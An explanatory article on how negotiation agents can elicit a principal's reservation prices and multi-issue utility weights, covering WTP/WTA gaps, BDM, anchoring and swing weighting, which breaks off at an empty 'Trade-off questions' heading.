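# Eliciting human valuations to build utility functions for negotiation agents

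## What a negotiating agent needs to know about the person it represents

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains on behalf of a person or firm, called its *principal*. It trades offers with another party, human or machine, until the two sides agree or one of them breaks off. Researchers have worked on such programs since the early 1980s, and many recent ones run on large language models, which let them negotiate in ordinary prose over a used car or a service contract. Before the first offer, the agent needs a description of what its principal wants in a form it can calculate with, because skilful bargaining for the wrong outcome doesn't help the principal. *Elicitation* is the process of getting that description from the principal through questions, choices or tasks.

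A tenant's agent negotiating with a landlord over a flat might have three *issues* to settle: the monthly rent (900 to 1,200 pounds, in steps of 100), the length of the lease (6 or 12 months), and whether the flat comes furnished. Each issue has its own set of options. An *outcome* is a complete deal, with one option chosen for every issue, such as 1,000 pounds for 12 months, unfurnished. In this example there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible outcomes.

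The tenant prefers a low rent, a long lease and a furnished flat. These preferences identify the best outcome, 900 pounds for 12 months, furnished, and the worst, 1,200 pounds for 6 months, unfurnished. They don't settle whether the tenant would rather pay 900 pounds for 6 months in an unfurnished flat or 1,100 pounds for 12 months in a furnished one. Most of a landlord's proposals will involve trade-offs like this, because a landlord who gives way on one issue usually wants something back on another. To rank such deals, the agent needs a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the principal prefers. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Renting, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) uses a common convention in which the worst outcome scores 0, the best scores 1, and the score for a whole deal is a weighted sum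 of the scores for the separate issues.

The agent also needs to know how much the person values ending the negotiation without a deal, which is called the *reservation value*. For the tenant, this depends on the alternatives, which may include another flat or a friend's sofa. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, define the reservation value as the utility of a disagreement, which makes it the lowest utility at which an offer is still acceptable.

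### Reservation prices and surplus

When price is the only issue, the reservation value becomes a *reservation price*. A buyer's reservation price is the most they would pay for the object, or their *willingness to pay* (WTP). A seller's is the lowest price they would accept for it, or their *willingness to accept* (WTA).

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 380 pounds for a second-hand bicycle and its owner would sell it for 300 or more. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no sale. If the owner wanted at least 400, no price would suit both. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, describe the general case as a space of possible agreements in which each party has a region it would accept. A deal is possible only where these regions overlap, so if they don't, further negotiation is useless unless a party changes what it will accept.

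The gain from a deal, measured from the reservation values, is the *surplus*. At a price of *p* pounds the buyer gains 380 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 300, which always add up to 80. Raising the price from 340 to 360 pounds just moves 20 pounds of gain from the buyer to the seller, so haggling over price alone cannot enlarge the surplus. With several issues the total can change. A landlord with a spare bed and sofa in storage may give up very little by furnishing the flat, while the tenant would otherwise have to buy both, so they may both prefer a furnished flat at a slightly higher rent. An agent can find such trades only if it knows how much its principal cares about one issue compared with another.

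### Offering, accepting and walking away

Jennings and colleagues put the minimum for a negotiating agent at two abilities, making proposals and answering them. An agent that can also break off uses its utility function at three moments, and Baarslag and Gerding cover all of them with one formula. The value of proposing an outcome ω is

$$v(\omega) = p\,U(\omega) + (1-p)\,\alpha$$

where *U*(ω) is the outcome's utility for the principal, *p* is the probability that the other side accepts it, and α is what the agent can expect from carrying on after a refusal. The agent works this out for every outcome it might propose, and adds "no deal" to the list as a dummy offer worth the reservation value. Then it picks the highest. If the winner is an outcome that the other side has already offered, the agent accepts; if it is the dummy, the agent breaks off; otherwise it sends the winner as its next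 offer. The gaps between utilities matter here as well as their order, because the agent multiplies them by probabilities.

*A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) uses a dinner example to show how to choose an offer with the formula. Bo wants to eat out with a friend, Ace, and has time for a single proposal.

| Proposal | Utility for Bo | Chance that Ace agrees | Expected utility, nothing to fall back on | Expected utility, fallback worth 0.2 |
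|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

If Bo has no fallback option, Bo should propose fast food. But if the agent's utility estimate is wrong and Bo's real utility for fast food is 0.1, that proposal is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is 0.11 less than suggesting the Italian place.

Errors in valuing an offer tend to do more harm when the other side has already made it, because no chance of rejection reduces the expected loss. In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is buying software for a user, Alice, and the supplier has made two offers. From past dealings, the agent can tell only that the first is worth between 0 and 1 to her and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent could also propose a third option, worth 0.8 to 0.9, which the supplier would accept with probability one half.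 Going without the software is worth 0.2.

If the talks are nearly over, a refusal leaves Alice with her reservation value of 0.2, so proposing the third option is worth about 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.525. An agent that used midpoints for the values it didn't know would score both standing proposals at 0.5 and reject them. If the first was really worth 0.9 to Alice, she would lose 0.375 on average. Without the third option, the agent could make the opposite mistake by accepting the first proposal because its midpoint is above 0.2. If that proposal was really worth 0.1, Alice would be worse off than if she had never sent an agent. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, accepting leaves her below her reservation value one time in five. Baarslag and Gerding prevent this with a rule that their agent may send or accept only offers whose utility it has already learned from the user.

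The most obvious harm from a wrong reservation value is that the agent walks away from a deal it should accept, or accepts one it should refuse. If the agent for the buyer who would pay up to 380 pounds for a bicycle uses a limit of 350, it will break off talks with a seller who won't go below 360, and the two sides will lose a deal worth 20 pounds to them together. If it uses a limit of 420, it might pay 400, which leaves the buyer 20 pounds worse off than with no bicycle. The buyer can see the overpayment on the receipt but may never notice the lost deal, because someone who hears only that the talks failed can't tell whether the seller was stubborn or the agent was badly informed.

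The reservation value also affects the opening proposal. If Bo has a freezer meal worth 0.2 in case the plan falls through, the best proposal becomes sushi (last column of the table). Sushi is unlikely to be accepted, but Bo now has a meal to fall back on if it is rejected. An agent that ignores the freezer meal still proposes fast food and forgoes 0.05, while an agent that counts on a meal Bo doesn't have proposes sushi and forgoes 0.09.

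### Assigned values and people's own values

Florijn and colleagues simply assume that sushi is worth 0.9 to Bo. Most negotiation experiments do much the same, using *induced values*, which are payoffs the researcher assigns to each participant or agent for every outcome. An agent that works for a real tenant has to start from *elicited values*, which someone must first obtain from the tenant.

Induced values are useful because the researcher knows exactly what every deal is worth to each side, and so can compare two bargaining strategies by their scores over thousands of games. Renting and colleagues trained their agent this way, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) on randomly generated negotiation problems with between 200 and 1,000 possible outcomes each. Their set-up also fixes the payoff for failing to agree at 0, the same as for the worst possible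 deal. The agent therefore never has a good reason to walk away, so its results are no evidence of whether it could recognize when it should.

*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) gives direct evidence that findings on induced values, which experimenters assign, may not hold for people's own values. The experimenters ran a series of markets with 44 students at Cornell University. In the first three, students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a sum that differed from student to student. The experimenters then gave every other student a coffee mug that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore. The class held four markets in mugs under nearly the same rules, followed by four in boxed pens. In each market, students marked on a form whether they would trade at each price.

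If owning an object does not change its worth to a person, about half the objects should change hands, because they were assigned at random. Students made 33 token trades over three markets, the same number as predicted, but mugs traded at 20% of the predicted volume and pens at 41%. The median owner asked more than twice what the median buyer would pay, and repeating the markets did not close the gap. Confusion about the forms or a habit of haggling is a poor explanation, because the same students had just traded tokens as theory predicts.

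An agent trading a mug needs to know both what the person would pay for it and what they would accept to sell it. If it sells a student's mug at the price the same student would have paid for it, it will probably sell too cheaply. A designer who had tested only with tokens would miss this and conclude that one number per person and object is enough for both buying and selling.

An assigned payoff leaves out other things that people care about. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that people often struggle to express their preferences, that their willingness to accept an agreement depends partly on how it was reached and described, and that preferences can drift over weeks or months. A token, by contrast, has one redemption value, printed on a form. Success with tokens is therefore evidence that an agent can bargain from a correct value,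 but it doesn't show whether a person could have supplied that value.

Most tests of language-model agents keep to the older pattern. In the benchmarks reviewed in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the agent either negotiates for itself or works from a description of its user written beforehand. The researchers tested whether this matters by running two versions of seven games with set payoffs, including the sale of a used car and the division of food, water and firewood between two campers. They did 11,200 runs in all across eight models. In one version, the agent's instructions included its user's private values. In the other, the agent had to ask the user, played by a language model, over a private channel.

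The side with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average. The gain vanished when the simulated user answered only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", and there was no significant difference in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods. So the way an agent learns preferences can change the deal even when the preferences stay fixed. But the researchers had also assigned the simulated user its values, which it could read in its instructions. A real principal, such as a tenant wondering what a longer lease is worth, has no such instructions to read.

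### How elicitation became a named challenge

In 2001, Jennings and colleagues observed that game theory assumes an agent's preferences over outcomes are known, while people find it extremely hard to define their preferences consistently. They thought the assumption was harmless for someone buying a particular CD as cheaply as possible, but much less so once a deal involved several issues. They also listed how users instruct their agents among the broader problems the field had neglected, and found "virtually no work" on it.

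Sixteen years later, Baarslag and colleagues revisited that paper's challenges. They named three major ones for autonomous negotiation, listing "domain knowledge and preference elicitation" first, followed by a long-term perspective and user trust. They wrote that an agent must strike deals with limited information about its user and also decide what else is worth asking, given that users tire of questions. They judged this challenge "for the most part still unaddressed" since 2001, and noted that truly autonomous negotiators had rarely reached real-world use.

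Their survey of the field suggests why there had been so little work on eliciting preferences. Trading programs and auction bots mostly followed simple rules that their designers had set in advance. The agents in the annual research competition exercised far more judgement, but took preferences as given. Negotiation support systems involved users, but also left the decisions to them. Each line of work could make progress without a method for eliciting a person's utility function, which is essential only for an agent that acts alone on behalf of a particular person.

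A negotiating agent needs domain knowledge, including which issues are up for negotiation, as well as the person's preferences. Before anyone can ask a tenant how much a longer lease matters, someone has to include lease length as an issue. If the model of the negotiation leaves out pets, the agent will serve a dog owner badly however carefully it asks about rent. Baarslag and colleagues doubted that ordinary users could build such models unaided and expected experts to do part of the work. They recommended asking about preferences during the negotiation, when the agent can see which answers would affect its next move. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* (Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, 2023) instead studied a short series of questions before the talks begin, and still called elicitation a "critical challenge".

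## Finding out what a single object is worth to someone

When an agent buys or sells one object and only the price is negotiable, it needs one number from its principal, the reservation price. Few people have that number ready, and their answer depends on how the question is asked. Economists and market researchers elicit it with several procedures, which differ mainly in what the answer commits the person to.

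### Questions without consequences

The easiest procedure is to ask an open question, such as "What is the most you would pay for this bicycle?" Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, review the usual objections. People find it hard to come up with a figure from nothing. The question also makes them think about price more than they would in a shop, and anyone who suspects that the answer will affect future prices has a reason to misstate it.

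A price list splits the problem into smaller decisions by having the buyer mark yes or no beside each price in a column. Someone who marks yes up to 360 pounds and no from 380 has a limit between the two. A shorter variant, choice bracketing, first asks a few yes-or-no questions, each based on the previous answer, then asks the open question if the buyer refuses the final price.

Choice-based conjoint analysis never asks for a limit at all. The person chooses several times among products that differ in price and other features, always with the option of taking none, and the researcher works out from the choices how much utility each feature adds. The person's WTP is then the highest price *p* that satisfies

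$$u_{\text{product}} + u_{\text{price}}(p) \ge u_{\text{none}}$$

If the bicycle scores 2.4 before price is counted, taking nothing scores 0.5, and each pound of price subtracts 0.005, the highest price worth paying is (2.4 − 0.5) / 0.005 = 380 pounds.

### Procedures that reward a true answer

A person can answer any of these questions carelessly and lose nothing. A real purchase has consequences, because the seller posts a price and the person either pays it or leaves without the bicycle. The person gains nothing by lying, since the price won't move, but the choice shows only whether the price is within their limit. A buyer who pays 300 pounds might have gone to 310 or to 500. A researcher can offer different prices to different people and learn how demand falls as the price rises, but this doesn't reveal any one person's limit.

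The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, gets a figure from every bidder. Each submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the bicycle is worth 380 pounds to a bidder and the best rival bid is 360. A bid of 380 wins it for 360, a gain of 20, while a bid of 350 loses the bicycle and forgoes that gain. If the best rival bid is 400, a bid of 420 wins, but the bidder pays 20 more than the bicycle is worth to them. Because rival bids set the price, a bidder's own bid affects only whether they win, so no bid does better than the true value. Economists call such a procedure *incentive-compatible*. The familiar auction with rising bids lacks this property in theory, and it shows where every losing bidder stopped but not how high the winner would have gone.

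In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a procedure, now known as BDM, that works with a single participant because it replaces rival bidders with a random draw. The buyer states a maximum price, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at or below the buyer's maximum, the buyer must buy at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale. A seller instead states a minimum price and sells at the drawn price if it is at or above that minimum.

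Suppose the bicycle is worth 380 pounds to a buyer, and every price between 0 and 500 pounds is equally likely. The table shows the buyer's gain or loss in pounds for three amounts the buyer might state.

| Stated limit | Price drawn: 300 | 360 | 400 | 450 | Average cost of misstating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | +80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 380 (true) | +80 | +20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 420 | +80 | +20 | −20 | 0 | 1.60 |

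Understating the bicycle's value only cancels purchases the buyer would have welcomed, at prices between 340 and 380, and never lowers the price. Overstating it only adds purchases at a loss, at prices between 380 and 420. At any other price the misstatement changes nothing, so stating the true value is best whatever price is drawn.

The last column follows from a short formula. If the true value is *v*, the stated limit is *s* and prices run evenly from 0 to *R*, a misstatement costs on average

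$$\frac{(s-v)^2}{2R}$$

An error of 40 pounds therefore costs 40² / 1,000 = 1.60 pounds, and an error of 100 pounds costs 10 pounds. Under BDM, people do best by stating their true value, but they have little reason to work it out to within 40 pounds. An agent that later bargains with a limit 40 pounds too high can lose the full 40 pounds in one deal.

### Whether participants understand BDM

The argument for BDM assumes that participants understand it. Cason and Plott (2014) tested this with an item that was worth exactly $2 to participants, because the experimenters would pay them that much for it. The right asking price was therefore $2. According to *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014), a working paper that examines their argument, 83% of participants named a price more than 5 cents away from $2. After feedback and a second try, 69% still did. The wrong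 prices tended to be too high, and participants asked for more when the highest possible price was higher.

Cason and Plott suggest that many people mistake BDM for a more familiar arrangement, in which sellers receive the price they ask for. That mistake fits both patterns. If the drawn price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *P* dollars, someone who expects to receive their own asking price *a* will want to maximize (*a* − 2)(*P* − *a*)/*P*, which peaks at *a* = (*P* + 2)/2. They would ask for $4 when the top price is $6, and $5 when it is $8. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the errors.

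People seem to make fewer mistakes when BDM is presented as a price list, where each row is an ordinary choice at a fixed price and the experimenter draws one row to carry out. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran this version with 59 students at Simon Fraser University. In two practice markets for tokens with assigned values, the students' choices implied 13 trades in the first, against a predicted 14, and 16 in the second, against a predicted 17. This test is less strict than Cason and Plott's, since the prices went up in steps of 50 cents and individual mistakes don't show up in a count of trades if they cancel out or never affect a sale. Still, errors as common as those in the $2 test would probably have moved the count further from the prediction.

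### What people say they would pay and what they pay

Even people who understand the question perfectly may answer differently when no money is at stake. Researchers call the difference *hypothetical bias*. To measure it, Schmidt and Bijmolt collected 77 studies that each measured WTP for a product or service in two ways, by asking people to state it and by using a procedure with real payment. Across 115 comparisons, stated WTP was on average 21% higher than real WTP, though in 16 of them real WTP was higher. The size of the difference also varied, and the average excludes two extreme results, one of them from a study in which people said $109 and paid $12.

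Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking people outright measures real WTP more accurately than indirect methods such as conjoint analysis. Many marketing researchers had assumed the reverse, because choosing among products is more like shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that, for everyday goods and a mixed group of participants, direct questions overstate real WTP by 9% and indirect methods by 19%. For specialty goods, which buyers search for with unusual effort, the figures are 28% and 40%. In samples made up only of students, direct questions understated WTP by 2% and indirect methods overstated it by 7%. The larger error for specialty goods is a problem for negotiation agents, because people are more likely to use an agent to buy a rare guitar than a tube of toothpaste.

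The "real" figures in these comparisons come mostly from auctions and BDM, so any confusion those procedures cause can distort them. The ratio of stated to real WTP was about 20% higher in studies that ran mock auctions or other training before the real measurement, which hints that this confusion matters. Trained participants may bid less, which would mean that some untrained participants bid too much by mistake. But the studies with and without training also differ in other ways.

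In bargaining, an inflated limit allows the agent to make losing deals. Suppose the bicycle is worth 380 pounds to the buyer, who overstates by the average 21% and tells the agent 460. If the seller won't go below 430, the agent can agree to 430 and leave the buyer 50 pounds worse off than with no bicycle. An inflated limit can also hurt the buyer when the seller would accept less. If the seller would take 300, an agent that settles halfway between the seller's minimum and its own limit would pay 340 with the correct limit and 380 with the inflated one. The second deal looks acceptable, but the buyer's entire gain of 40 pounds goes to the seller.

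Dividing every stated limit by 1.21 would correct this example, but an average across studies predicts one person's error poorly. If a buyer had truthfully answered 380, the agent's limit would be 314. It would refuse to buy at 350, and the buyer would miss a gain of 30. A firm that runs many agents could estimate a correction for its own users and kind of goods by comparing what users said they would pay with what they later paid.

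### Buying prices and selling prices

Owners tend to ask more for an object than buyers will pay. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, who found this gap in their mug markets, call it the *endowment effect* and explain it by *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. An owner sees selling the mug as a loss, so their WTA rises above their WTP. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (1998) notes that earlier researchers had usually found WTA substantially larger than WTP for other goods too.

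One rival explanation is that sellers overstate their minimum to push up the market price. The BDM price list tested this by drawing the price at random, so sellers couldn't influence it. After practice rounds with tokens, the same students priced real mugs. The median seller wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. Only six mugs would have been traded, compared with an expected 14.5.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran another experiment to separate reluctance to sell from reluctance to buy. They divided 77 students into sellers, who had a mug, buyers, who didn't, and *choosers*, who had no mug but could pick either a mug or a sum of money at each price on the list. Sellers and choosers had the same options, since both would go home with either a mug or cash. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, but the median chooser valued it at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. When the experiment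 was repeated with 117 students and price tags left on the mugs, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore comes from reluctance to sell.

The researchers also had 35 pairs of students bargain face to face, which is the closest their experiments come to an agent's task. First, one member of each pair held a ticket worth $3 to them and $5 to their partner, and 29 pairs agreed on a sale. Then the other member, who had won a 400-gram Swiss chocolate bar in a simple game, could sell it to their partner. If owning the bar didn't affect how much people valued it, about 17.5 sales would be expected, but only seven took place. The students had just shown that they could agree on a price when one suited both sides, so sales were probably low because fewer such prices existed for the chocolate.

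Plott and Zeiler disputed this reading of the mug experiments. They noted that researchers had used different safeguards against confusion, such as anonymity, practice and incentive-compatible procedures, and had reported very different gaps. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), they applied all the safeguards together. Participants were trained extensively in a modified BDM and completed 14 paid practice rounds, in which they priced small sums of money and lotteries. When they then priced mugs, there was no gap between WTA and WTP.

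The practice rounds were also disputed. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden reassessed the experiment and confirmed that the gap for mugs disappears under this procedure, but found that a gap for lotteries persists. They suggested that winnings from the practice rounds might have made people more willing to spend money on the mugs. Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that they had never claimed to remove every gap. They said that the lottery rounds were training, that participants were still making obvious errors in them, and that the paper disputed only the use of mug experiments as proof of an endowment effect. They also rejected the winnings explanation as inconsistent with other data.

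Later studies contradicted their result even for mugs. Fehr and colleagues (2015) used a similar procedure and found that the gap remained, even among participants who had never made a plainly irrational choice in the paid practice rounds. It appeared again when the researchers replaced the mugs with USB sticks. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* reports a similar result using a price-list BDM. To check who understood the procedure, the researchers had participants price a known sum of money and calculate the payoffs from their choices. The gap persisted among those who passed. Confusion about BDM is real, but it can't be the whole cause of the gap. Why the full training removed the gap in some laboratories and not in others remains unexplained.

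Market experience doesn't reliably eliminate the gap between selling and buying prices either, although the ratio of the two fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five rounds in one of Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's experiments. They also cite earlier work by Brookshire and Coursey, in which the ratio dropped from 77 in hypothetical survey answers to 6.1 in the first auction that could be binding, but only to 5.6 by the last. Nearly all of that drop came with the prospect of real payment, before the participants had any experience of it.

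Whether a seller's agent should use the owner's asking price as its limit depends on how this dispute is resolved. Suppose the owner, like the median seller, asks $7.12 for the mug, and a buyer offers $5. If parting with the mug would hurt the owner as much as losing $7.12, the agent should refuse. If the owner would soon forget the mug and value the cash as the choosers did, the right limit is $3.12, and refusing costs the owner $1.88. Lowering the limit without asking the owner would be worse than missing such deals, though, because the agent would then sell things the owner wanted to keep.

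An agent could ask the owner both questions: "Would you sell the mug for $5?" and "If you didn't have the mug yet, would you take it or $5?" If the answers conflict, the owner can decide which one the agent should follow. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expect no endowment effect for goods that people hold for resale or can easily replace at a lower price, so the two answers should agree for those goods. The agent therefore needs to probe a bicycle dealer's stated minimum less than that of someone selling the bicycle they learned to ride on.

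### Anchors

A third distortion comes from numbers the person has just seen. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) had 55 students turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of several products at that price, then stated the most they would pay, with a random draw so that their answers could lead to a real purchase. Although the digits carry no information about the products, students with digits in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16.

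An effect of that size would make any stated limit nearly meaningless, but later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tried similar manipulations with both buyers and sellers of everyday goods and lotteries, and found weak effects or none. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, in which people named the payment they wanted for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much smaller effect than the original.

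The numbers in these experiments are obviously irrelevant, but an advertised price or the other side's opening offer can be informative. A buyer who sees a bicycle listed at £450 may raise their limit because they reasonably conclude that it is better than it looks, or only because they have seen the number, and we can't tell which from the limit they state. If the buyer's real limit is £380 but they say £410 after seeing the listing, the agent can again close a deal at a loss of up to £30. A simple precaution is to ask for the limit before showing the price. This conflicts with the advice to question the user during the talks, when the agent knows which answers matter, because by then the other side has already named its figures.

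The procedures may differ in how far they expose people to anchors. The top and bottom figures on a price list may suggest what a sensible answer looks like, whereas an open question shows no figures. Conjoint analysis involves many choices in a row, and Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people may make the first one more or less at random and then stay consistent with it, which would give stable but wrong results. In *Hitting the bullseye*, Schmidt, Steiner and colleagues use anchoring theory to compare open and closed questions about products that don't exist yet, and remark that little is known about how anchoring bias differs between methods.

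### Choosing a procedure for an agent's limit

An agent can rarely reproduce laboratory conditions. BDM with real payment requires a seller who is willing to part with the object at a random price, and the owner of a particular second-hand bicycle won't agree to that. A second-price auction requires several bidders for the same object. If the seller can arrange either one, the object will often be sold before the agent starts negotiating. These procedures are more useful to developers, who could run a price-list BDM for ordinary goods with a sample of users, ask similar users the simpler questions an agent would ask, and measure how far the answers differ from the BDM valuations.

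Real purchases are arguably the most honest evidence of what an object is worth to someone, and an agent that serves the same person repeatedly collects this evidence without extra effort. If the person paid 45 pounds for a concert ticket last month and turned down a similar one at 70, the most they would pay at that time was somewhere between the two. The agent has no such history when the person is buying an unusual object for the first time.

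That leaves the open question and the price list for most users. The open question takes seconds and shows the person no figures that could influence the answer. The price list takes longer, but each row presents the decision the agent will later make for its principal, whether to buy at that price or walk away. Saying yes to 360 and no to 380 also shows a person what the limit will do, which someone who just types "400" may not have considered. A sensible approach is to ask the open question first, before the user sees any asking price, and then test the answer with two or three yes-or-no questions around it. For a limit of 400, "The seller's final price is 395. Shall I buy it, or come back with nothing?" is a better check than asking whether the user is sure. The question is still hypothetical, and it offers no protection against a user who deliberately misstates the limit to their own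 agent.

A buyer's stated limit is more likely to be too high than too low, so the agent should check it again when the price gets close, before committing the money. A seller's stated limit may also be too high, so the agent should check it before breaking off talks, by asking whether the seller would accept the buyer's best offer. That question is a real choice at a fixed price, the kind people find easiest to answer truthfully.

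## Scoring deals with several issues

A single price limit is enough for judging offers on a bicycle, but the tenant's agent has to compare deals that differ in rent, lease and furniture all at once. The usual approach is to break the judgement into parts. The tenant scores the options within each issue, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and gives each issue a weight. The agent then adds up the weighted scores:

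$$u(\omega)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,v_i(\omega_i),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i=1$$

Here ω is an outcome, *m* is the number of issues, ω*ᵢ* is the outcome's option for issue *i*, *vᵢ* is the score of that option, and *wᵢ* is the issue's weight. Any rule of this form is an *additive utility function*.

The formula greatly reduces the number of questions needed. The energy-trading scenario in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, by Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, has five issues and 7,203 possible outcomes, but an additive function for it needs only about 30 numbers. But the formula assumes that a longer lease adds the same amount to every deal's score, whatever the rent and furniture, which isn't true for everyone.

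### Scoring the options

Lease and furniture have two options each, so their scores are 0 and 1. Rent is harder to score, especially if the landlord will now consider any figure between 900 and 1,200 pounds instead of steps of 100. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes bisection, a way to find the scores in between. The tenant names a rent *x* such that a cut from 1,200 to *x* would please them exactly as much as a further cut from *x* to 900. That rent scores 0.5, and asking the same question about each half gives the rents that score 0.25 and 0.75.

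A tenant who answers 1,050 values every pound equally, so their scores lie on a straight line. A tenant who can barely afford 1,200 might answer 1,100, because the first 100 pounds off would help them as much as the next 200. A program that assumed a straight line would score a rent of 1,100 at 0.33 for this second tenant, instead of 0.5. The rest of the example uses the first tenant.

For options without a natural unit, Morton suggests asking about imagined changes. A house buyer imagines their house moving from the outer zone of a city to the centre, and then imagines it moving only to the middle zone. The buyer says what fraction of the pleasure of the first move the second would give. An answer of two thirds gives the middle zone a score of 0.67. It also implies that moving from the outer zone to the middle is worth twice as much as moving from the middle to the centre, which the buyer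 can confirm or correct.

### Weights depend on the range of options

The quickest way to get weights is *direct rating*, in which the person states them. According to Aalto University's *Web-HIPRE Help*, users of Web-HIPRE, a decision-analysis program, type numbers or move a slider, and the program rescales the weights to sum to 1. Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2018), in *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems*, note that direct rating is widely used in negotiation teaching and software because it demands little of the user. They use data from Inspire, an online negotiation system whose users divide 100 points among the issues and rate the options. Inspire then shows users a few complete deals with total scores, and if they change a total that looks wrong, it recalculates the ratings.

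Our tenant might say that rent is by far the most important thing about a flat, and give 60 points to rent, 20 to the lease and 20 to furniture. But the question "How important is rent?" leaves out the rents the tenant is choosing between. A difference of 300 pounds a month matters more than a difference of 10, and we can't tell from the 60 points which difference the tenant had in mind.

*Swing weighting* includes each issue's range in the question. Morton's version starts with the worst option on every issue, which for the tenant is 1,200 pounds for 6 months, unfurnished. The tenant then imagines a fairy godmother who offers to improve one issue from its worst option to its best, and says which improvement, or *swing*, they would choose first, second and third. The first choice gets 100 points, and the tenant rates the others against it. Suppose the tenant chooses cutting the rent to 900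 pounds first, then gives 80 points to extending the lease to 12 months and 70 to furnishing the flat. The points add up to 250, so the weights are 100/250 = 0.40, 80/250 = 0.32 and 70/250 = 0.28.

Now the landlord makes two offers, both unfurnished. Offer A is 1,050 pounds for 12 months, and offer B is 900 pounds for 6 months.

| | Rent | Lease | Furniture | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
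| Option scores, A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Option scores, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Swing weights | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 + 0.32 = **0.52** | **0.40** |
| Importance ratings | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 + 0.20 = **0.50** | **0.60** |

The two sets of weights rank the offers in opposite orders. Converting the weights into money shows why. With swing weights, 300 pounds of monthly rent is worth 0.40, so the longer lease, at 0.32, is worth 240 pounds a month. Offer A includes the longer lease and costs only 150 pounds a month more than B, so A is better. With the importance ratings, the longer lease is worth only 100 pounds a month, so B is better. The tenant who gave rent 60 points probably never meant to value the lease at 100 pounds a month, and nothing in the question showed them that they were doing so.

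Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts who don't know the mathematical theory make this mistake and assess weights from importance alone. The British government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), warns against it with the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is highly important to them, but it should have very little weight if all the cars on their list are about equally safe.

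Changing the range must therefore change the weights. If the landlord rules out any rent above 1,000 pounds and the agent redraws the rent scale to run from 900 to 1,000, the rent swing is a third of its old size and should get about 33 points. The new weights are 0.18, 0.44 and 0.38. An agent that redrew the scale but kept the weight of 0.40 would treat a saving of 100 pounds as if it were 300. The agent doesn't need to redraw the scale, though, because the original still gives correct scores for the remaining rents. The original scale also extends to rents outside the range if the tenant's scores continue in a straight line. A rent of 1,300 pounds would then score −0.33.

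Asking about swings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking for weights while varying the ranges. Direct importance ratings hardly changed with the range. Swing weights and weights from trade-off questions changed more, but still less than they should have. On an index where 0 means people ignore the range and 1 means they adjust fully, *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) puts Fischer's results at 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) also found too little adjustment with both of the methods it tested.

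Monat's car example shows that an index of 0.62 can still be too low. A buyer who gives price 70% of the weight is choosing among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching the price scale over that $200 range makes the cheapest car win clearly, although the most expensive is better on mileage, performance and style. The most expensive car wins by 8.2 points to 1.8 with fully adjusted weights, but the cheapest still wins narrowly, by 5.07 to 4.94, with the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62.

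Monat proposes keeping people's importance ratings but changing the scales, so that 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best prices the buyer can imagine rather than the worst and best on the list. A $200 difference then barely changes the score. This helps only if the buyer has the scale's range in mind when rating importance. For a tenant negotiating over three issues, it seems easier to state the range in the question and then check the answer in pounds.

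### Trade-off questions

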